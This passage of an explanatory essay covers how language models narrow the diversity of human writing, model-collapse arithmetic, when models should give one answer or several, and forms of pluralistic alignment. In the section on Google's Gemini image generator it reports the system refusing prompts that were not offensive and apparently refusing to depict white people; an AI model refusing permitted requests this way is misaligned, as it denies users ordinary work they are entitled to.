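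Participants then wrote stories without being offered a plot, with the option of using one, or with the option of using up to five. Stories in the two assisted groups were no more alike than the unassisted ones. By the original measure, similarity to the group was 0.49 points lower with one plot and 0.36 lower with up to five, but neither difference was statistically significant. In another analysis, stories were significantly more diverse with one plot, but this was not significant in a more cautious test that counted each story once.

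The experiment had only 97 usable stories, and Wan and Kalman call it a proof of concept. It also had no group that received uniform ideas, so the evidence that variety made the difference comes from comparing two experiments with different participants and models. The one-plot effects in the two experiments differ by about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive. Wan and Kalman examined the stories' diversity but not their quality, so it is unclear whether writers given varied plots still get the individual benefit.

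Another option is for people to come up with the ideas themselves and use AI later. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors with AI help at different stages. Most of the loss in collective diversity occurred when AI supplied the ideas. Mixing writers from different language backgrounds made the metaphors more varied, but with AI help this benefit remained only when people came up with the ideas themselves.

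### Could the narrowing last?

These experiments measure work that people produce with access to a model, but some researchers fear lasting effects. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that people absorb the models' common phrases and ways of reasoning, that this narrows what people write, and that developers then train new models on the narrower text. In a University of Copenhagen press release, the researchers who compared models with web search warn of "knowledge collapse", a lasting reduction in the range of what people know and pass on. Rios-Sialer argues that many small losses could gradually weaken people's influence over their own culture.

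Good evidence supports the first step, that people adopt what models suggest. Doshi and Hauser found that assisted writers' stories were about 5% more similar to the AI's idea than unassisted stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review, also reports that people who see AI ideas give answers more similar to those ideas, but it finds no single mechanism that explains the various effects.

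There is much less evidence that the habit persists once people stop using the tool. Padmakumar and He found no change in the text that people typed themselves, which suggests that the influence was limited to the words they pasted. But they studied single sessions, and repeated use could have a different effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer found some carry-over in a few studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. Dolan (2026) calls this result tentative in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Dolan also reports a small loss of diversity in published essays and artworks since AI tools became common. That is evidence of an effect outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the effect persists without the tools, because many of the writers and artists may still have been using them.

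The last step is that training on model-written text makes the next model narrower. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites two studies from 2024 in which repeated training on model output removed rare cases. Its own mathematics helps to explain this. Even a model with no systematic bias is on average slightly less varied than its source, because it learns from a finite sample. For a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in n examples, the expected collision probability, the chance that two answers match, is

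C_next = C + (1 − C)/n

The five coffee jokes start at 0.27. If each new model learned from only ten jokes by its predecessor, the figure would reach about 0.74 after ten rounds. With 1,000 jokes per round, it would still be 0.27. Common ideas are therefore unlikely to disappear from large datasets, but an idea that appears once in 10,000 texts has a 90% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. Real models also have biases, which can make their output more repetitive or more varied. In the same paper's experiments, some small models trained on artificial languages came out too repetitive and others too varied.

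These calculations assume that each model learns only from the previous one, but people continue to write. If an idea appears in 1% of human texts, models never use it, and models write half of all new text, the idea's share of new text drops to 0.5%. It stays there, even if every later model also omits the idea, unless models write a growing share of the text or people themselves use the idea less. The argument for a continuing collapse therefore depends heavily on whether habits persist, which is its least tested step.

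Some standardization may also be useful. Sourati and colleagues accept that it can make communication easier and reduce bias against nonstandard dialects. Polishing a text with a model also makes the writer's age, gender or politics harder to infer, which protects privacy. But it could also remove early signs of Alzheimer's disease that doctors might otherwise notice, such as missing function words.

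Recent models don't show the steady decline in diversity that a strong feedback loop would produce. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models can generate more diverse product ideas than older ones, though people's ideas are still more diverse. Wright and colleagues found mostly similar results for factual claims. Developers changed many other things between releases, so a weaker loop could still exist.

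Fine-tuning on human answers worked for opinion surveys. It might reverse the narrowing, but only while developers can still find answers that people wrote without AI.

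## When should a model give one answer, and when several?

Suppose many people ask a model to recommend one film for tonight. Film A would please 60% of them, film B another 30% and film C the last 10%. A model that always recommends A pleases 60% of its users. A model that draws its answer in proportion to demand pleases only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%, because it often gives people a film that someone else wanted. No other mixture beats 60% either. If the model recommends the films with probabilities q_A, q_B and q_C, the share of pleased users is

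0.6 q_A + 0.3 q_B + 0.1 q_C

This is a weighted average of the three shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

Variety therefore lowers satisfaction when each person sees one answer and the model knows nothing about them. It starts to help when people can see more than one answer.

| Policy | Users who get the film they want | Films each user reads about |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 1 |
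| One draw in proportion to demand | 46% | 1 |
| A and B together | 90% | 2 |
| All three together | 100% | 3 |
| A first, then B, then C if the user asks again | 100% | 1.5 on average |
| New draws in proportion until the user is pleased | 100% | 3 on average |

The best length for the list depends on how much effort each answer takes to read. If a pleased user gains 1 and reading each answer subtracts c, showing A alone is worth 0.6 − c and showing A and B is worth 0.9 − 2c. Adding B is worthwhile if c is below 0.3, and adding C only if c is below 0.1. A film title takes a second to read, so three titles are probably better than one, but few people want to read three 400-word stories to find the one they like. For long answers, the follow-up is better, but the model has to keep track of what it has already offered, since repeated independent draws take twice as many answers on average.

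Knowing something about the user also helps. Suppose half of the users are under 40. Of these, 90% want A and 10% want B. Of the older half, 30% want A, 50% want B and 20% want C. Overall, 60% still want A, 30% want B and 10% want C, but a model that recommends A to younger users and B to older ones gives 70% of users the answer they want, with only one answer each.

These figures measure only whether each person is pleased on one evening. Under the first policy, the same 40% are disappointed every time and everyone sees the same film. Individual ratings don't capture this group-level effect.

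### Eight kinds of request

All three films were valid answers, but a model first has to work out whether a request has several valid answers and how they may differ. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight kinds. The last three columns of the table show how many meaningfully different responses Claude 4 Sonnet gave in five attempts, according to language model judges.

| Kind of request | Example | What should differ | Plain request | Asked for "different" responses | Told what should differ |
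|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | The option | 2.14 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.85 |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The solution or method | 1.40 | 4.40 | 4.86 |
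| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.61 |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and the like | 1.47 | 3.05 | 4.20 |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view taken | 1.25 | 3.50 | 4.32 |

The last column comes from a two-step method. The model first assigns the prompt to one of the eight kinds. It then gets an instruction that names what should differ, if anything, and produces five responses in one reply. A second version asks for one new response at a time, with the earlier ones still in the conversation.

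Specifying how responses should differ helped most with creative writing and opinions. It also prevented unwanted variety with GPT-4o. When asked for five "different" responses to a question with one correct answer, GPT-4o gave 1.94 different answers on average, compared with 1.00 under the specific instruction.

The model may still give the same wrong answer all five times, though. Nearly all of the one-answer questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which GPT-4o's accuracy is below 40%. Because the instruction told the model to keep its answer the same, agreement among the five answers isn't evidence that the model is confident. With separate draws, the user could have seen any disagreement and suspected an error. Jain and colleagues report that their method often maintained accuracy on these questions, and sometimes improved it, compared with plain sampling.

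A score of 5.00 isn't always ideal for random choices either. Five rolls of a fair die show about 3.6 different numbers on average, and all five differ only 9% of the time. A list of five different rolls is fine if software then picks one of them at random, but it isn't a realistic series of rolls.

The method depends on the model classifying the prompt correctly in the first step, and models make mistakes there. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels on 82 to 86% of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B on 56% and Mistral 7B on 46%. A model that mistakes a factual question for an open one will then be told to give several answers.

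### Does the variety cost quality?

Jain and colleagues argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come largely from poor measures of both. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a general reward model, GPT-4o's more varied responses scored clearly lower on quality. When they instead counted meaningful differences and had judges grade each response against a checklist written for its prompt, the loss of quality was negligible for GPT-4o, though more noticeable for the two small open models.

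Two riddles in the paper illustrate the argument. The reward model scored the one with the answer "footsteps" 0.07 and the one with the answer "a map" 0.92, but both got the top checklist grade. A gap that large between two classic riddles is hard to defend, and it would make a method that only replaced one with the other seem to change quality.

But the checklists may be too lenient. Claude's checklist for a dad joke required the response to contain a joke, suit all ages, use puns or simple humour, and be concise. A weak pun meets all four requirements. Such a checklist measures validity better than quality, so it would miss much of the decline that people notice between a model's best joke and its fifth best. Because the study changed both measures at once, it is also hard to tell how much of the trade-off each change removed.

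The same categories can guide training. DARLING, the reinforcement learning method that multiplies a response's quality score by its difference from other responses, applies one notion of difference to every prompt. In an exploratory experiment, Jain and colleagues replaced its classifier with a judge that was given the prompt's category. For questions with one correct answer, they reversed the difference factor so that a response received a higher reward for agreeing with the others. The modified version increased meaningful variety on open prompts and suppressed it on closed ones. However, GPT-4o was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. Rewarding agreement on a factual question would also favour a shared mistake unless the quality score penalised it.

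### One request, several goals

The eight categories depend on how many valid answers a request has. Dhingra instead starts from the answer's purpose and describes four contexts in which people value variation differently.

| Context | Goal | Preferred behaviour | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and reasoning | Consistent | Invented or contradictory claims |
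| Interactional | Usefulness and novelty | Varied | Repetition |
| Societal | Fair representation of people | Varied | Stereotypes, or groups that never appear |
| Safety | Reliable limits on behaviour | Consistent | Harmful answers that slip through |

The eight categories work poorly for requests that belong to several contexts. The earlier question about severe chronic pain counts as a request for advice, so Jain and colleagues' method would instruct the model to give different views, without requiring the safe dose to stay the same. Dhingra's scheme would account for this because the request also has an epistemic goal and a safety goal.

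Personal recommendations need both variety and consistency too. Different users should get different suggestions, but each user's suggestions should fit the tastes that user has already expressed. If they fit too closely, the user never comes across anything new.

Some of these goals conflict. Dhingra cites research in which leaving age and race out of medical questions avoided stereotypes but made diagnoses less accurate, since both can be clinically relevant. In another cited study, reward models trained for safety gave lower scores to African American English, so training for consistent safety could also remove the dialect from a model's answers. The framework identifies such conflicts but, as Dhingra acknowledges, provides no method for resolving them.

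### When Google's image generator varied the wrong thing

A well-known failure came from an image generator, but a text model could make the same mistake. In February 2024 Google added images of people to its Gemini app, and three weeks later it paused the feature. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible for Google Search, conceded in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to show white people.

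Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan on two causes. Google had tuned the system to show a wide range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused prompts that weren't inherently offensive.

The original aim was reasonable, since a request for "a teacher" leaves the person's appearance open, and a generator that always drew the same kind of teacher would repeat a stereotype. But a request for a German soldier of 1943 leaves much less open. In Dhingra's terms, the tuning served the societal goal on prompts where the epistemic goal should have taken priority.

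A prompt can also fix some attributes and leave others open. According to 9to5Google, Google gave "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as examples of prompts for which users should get what they ask for. The first fixes the teacher's race but not the teacher's age or sex, or the look of the classroom. A system that classified whole prompts as either open or closed would either vary the teacher's race or fail to vary the other details.

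Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, more thorough evaluation and adversarial testing, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Tests on open prompts alone would have made the tuning look successful, because a range of people was the right result there, so prompts with a fixed answer are needed to expose the error.

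### Three ways to handle disagreement

Contested questions are harder than questions about films because pleasing the user isn't the only aim. A person who asks about abortion may want to hear the view they already hold, but a good answer might tell them why others disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent different opinions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In its invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

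| Form of pluralism | What the model does | How to test it | Counterpart in the film example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all three positions | Does the answer cover the views that people hold? | Showing A, B and C |
| Steerable | Answers from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | Does the answer follow that priority faithfully? | Using what the model knows about the user |
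| Distributional | Gives the three positions 50, 30 and 20% of the time | Do the model's shares match the population's? | Drawing in proportion to demand |

A model can be pluralistic in one sense but not in another. A model that always writes a good survey of the three positions is Overton-pluralistic, but because it never answers with just one, its answers can't match the share of the population that holds each position.

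### Presenting the range of views

The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole set, either over several responses or combined in one.

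In practice, someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, clustering their answers and setting a minimum level of support. In the earlier example, a 15% threshold would exclude film C, while a 5% threshold would keep it. A false belief shared by a third of the population could also count as reasonable under this definition. The definition therefore allows extra restrictions, but then the people who write them decide which views count.

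A common objection to presenting several views is that it can create false balance. If an answer gives each of three positions one paragraph, readers may assume that all three have similar support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that models have trouble doing this. In the streets example, adding "about half of residents" and "about one in five" would correct the impression in a few words. For an empirical dispute, the answer should state how strong the evidence for each view is rather than how many people believe it.

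*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks that directly test how well an answer covers different viewpoints. OvertonBench uses human judgments to score how many viewpoints an answer represents. PluralEval extracts opinions from real online discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model check which groups an answer expresses. Both benchmarks depend on grouping viewpoints correctly, so the paper instead compares model outputs with individual human responses. This can reveal details missing from the outputs, such as events or relationships in a story.

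*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measured coverage as the share of topics from human book reviews that appeared at least once in a model's reviews. For every model tested, coverage was higher when the model was asked to write as different people than when the temperature was varied. Gemini 2.5 reached 98% with these personas. Coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower. A model can mention a novel's plot, prose and ending somewhere in its reviews without ever writing a review that praises the prose and criticizes the ending.

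Models can also be trained to present several perspectives in one answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, had a main model gather views from smaller models, each trained on one community's texts, and used another model to summarize them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives by itself. This is simpler to run, but the views all come from one set of weights, so it matters more that the training examples reflect what people really think.

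### Following a chosen view

A steerable model answers from a specified perspective, such as a moral theory, a political tradition or a company's policy. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model so strongly aligned with one outlook that it can't adopt others is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. Developers still have to decide which perspectives to exclude, such as those expressed in hate speech.

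Steering by group membership risks stereotyping. In the film example, recommending B to every older user was the best single guess, but half of the older users wanted something else. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but a model told to answer a moral question "as a Muslim woman" or "as a farmer" may reduce a group's many views to one, and readers can't see what it left out. Sorensen and colleagues suggest testing combinations of attributes instead of one at a time. However, Wu and Bodhwani point out that a survey may contain very few people of a particular age, sex and religion, which makes its estimate for them unreliable. It is usually safer to steer by a value the user has stated than by one the model guesses from a trait.

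A model can also give the right output without following the chosen view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could apply the decision policies of different organizations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how closely their decision process followed the stated values. Suppose an employer wants to rank applicants by experience, but a model ranks them by the prestige of their schools. If the more experienced applicants usually attended more prestigious schools, most rankings will look right, but the model will rank an experienced applicant from an unknown school too low.

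### Matching a population

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in population g who give that answer. Matching P_M to P_H suits simulated surveys and studies of public opinion. It works much less well for a single person seeking advice, who would get one position at random. Sorensen and colleagues say that models already often give confident but inconsistent advice, and cite evidence that such advice affects people's judgments.

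Matching also means that common opinions come up most often, even harmful ones. In the streets example, the model would express the view of the 20% who want to keep the current access one time in five, while a model that always gave the majority's answer would never express it. But a view held by one person in 1,000 would almost never appear, however well argued it was. Somebody also has to choose which population to match. The choice is obvious for a national survey, but Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. And for many open questions, nobody has collected the human answers.

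A good overall match can hide large errors within subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group, yet it predicts the overall share of 50% exactly. They offer this as a mathematical possibility, not a finding about a real model. The possibility is a good reason to report subgroup results whenever the sample is large enough.

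*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested both steering and matching. It found that current post-training can make models worse at adjusting to information in the prompt, covering the valid answers and matching a target distribution, though it helps on tasks with one correct answer. The paper adds a round of training on tasks built for these three abilities. It reports improvements in all three, and claims its method is the first to match distributions better than the pretrained models do. This fits the earlier result that fine-tuning on human survey answers restored a realistic spread. Models can learn to match a distribution if developers train them to, but ordinary post-training doesn't aim for this.

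The evidence is uneven across the three forms. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a pluralistic goal and the real people whose views defined success. These 29 contained 18 tests of matching, 16 of steering and only four of presenting a range of views. All four used a general population, so none checked whether an answer covered the views within a particular country or minority. Yet current assistants tend to give a balanced survey of positions when someone asks about a contested question.

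### What developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier version. Under those rules, the model should "assume an objective point of view" and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and no topic is off limits as long as the model obeys the spec's other limits. This roughly combines the first two forms of pluralism, with a neutral answer by default and a particular view on request. The listed rules don't require the model's answers to match the spread of views in a population.

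Rules of this kind govern what each reply contains. They can require an answer about abortion to present both sides fairly, but a model could follow them perfectly and still give the same joke to everyone who asks for one about coffee.

Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models and has released the text for anyone to use. Askell and Carlsmith credit many contributors in *Claude's constitution*, including several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit its values.

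Training on ranked responses could narrow a model's answers even if the constitution favours variety. If two film recommendations fit the constitution equally well, a strict ranking still puts one first, and preference optimization then makes that one more likely. Anthropic could avoid this by allowing ties or by ranking whole sets of responses. The effect would depend on how consistently the rankings favour the same answer, because random choices between equally good answers would roughly cancel out.

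### Who can still set the temperature?

Users have less direct control over variety than they once did. When Jain and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted temperatures up to 2, and Claude 4 Sonnet up to 1. In Parikh's census, requesting a temperature of 0 had no effect on Claude and recent GPT models, though the routing service may have caused this.

Losing this control may matter less than it seems, because a temperature setting applies to open and closed requests alike. The table shows the number of different responses in five attempts at the lowest and highest temperatures that Jain and colleagues used.

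| Model | Temperature | One correct answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2.68 | 2.22 | 1.61 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1.28 | 1.47 | 1.25 |

At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and Gemini gave more distinct answers to questions with one correct answer than to requests for creative writing. The factual questions were hard, so the models probably spread their probability over several guesses, which the higher temperature made more equally likely. Temperature added the least variety to opinions, where people differ most. A person who wants three film suggestions gets more from asking for three, either as a plain list or through verbalized sampling, than from raising the temperature,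 and a person who wants a particular viewpoint can name it.
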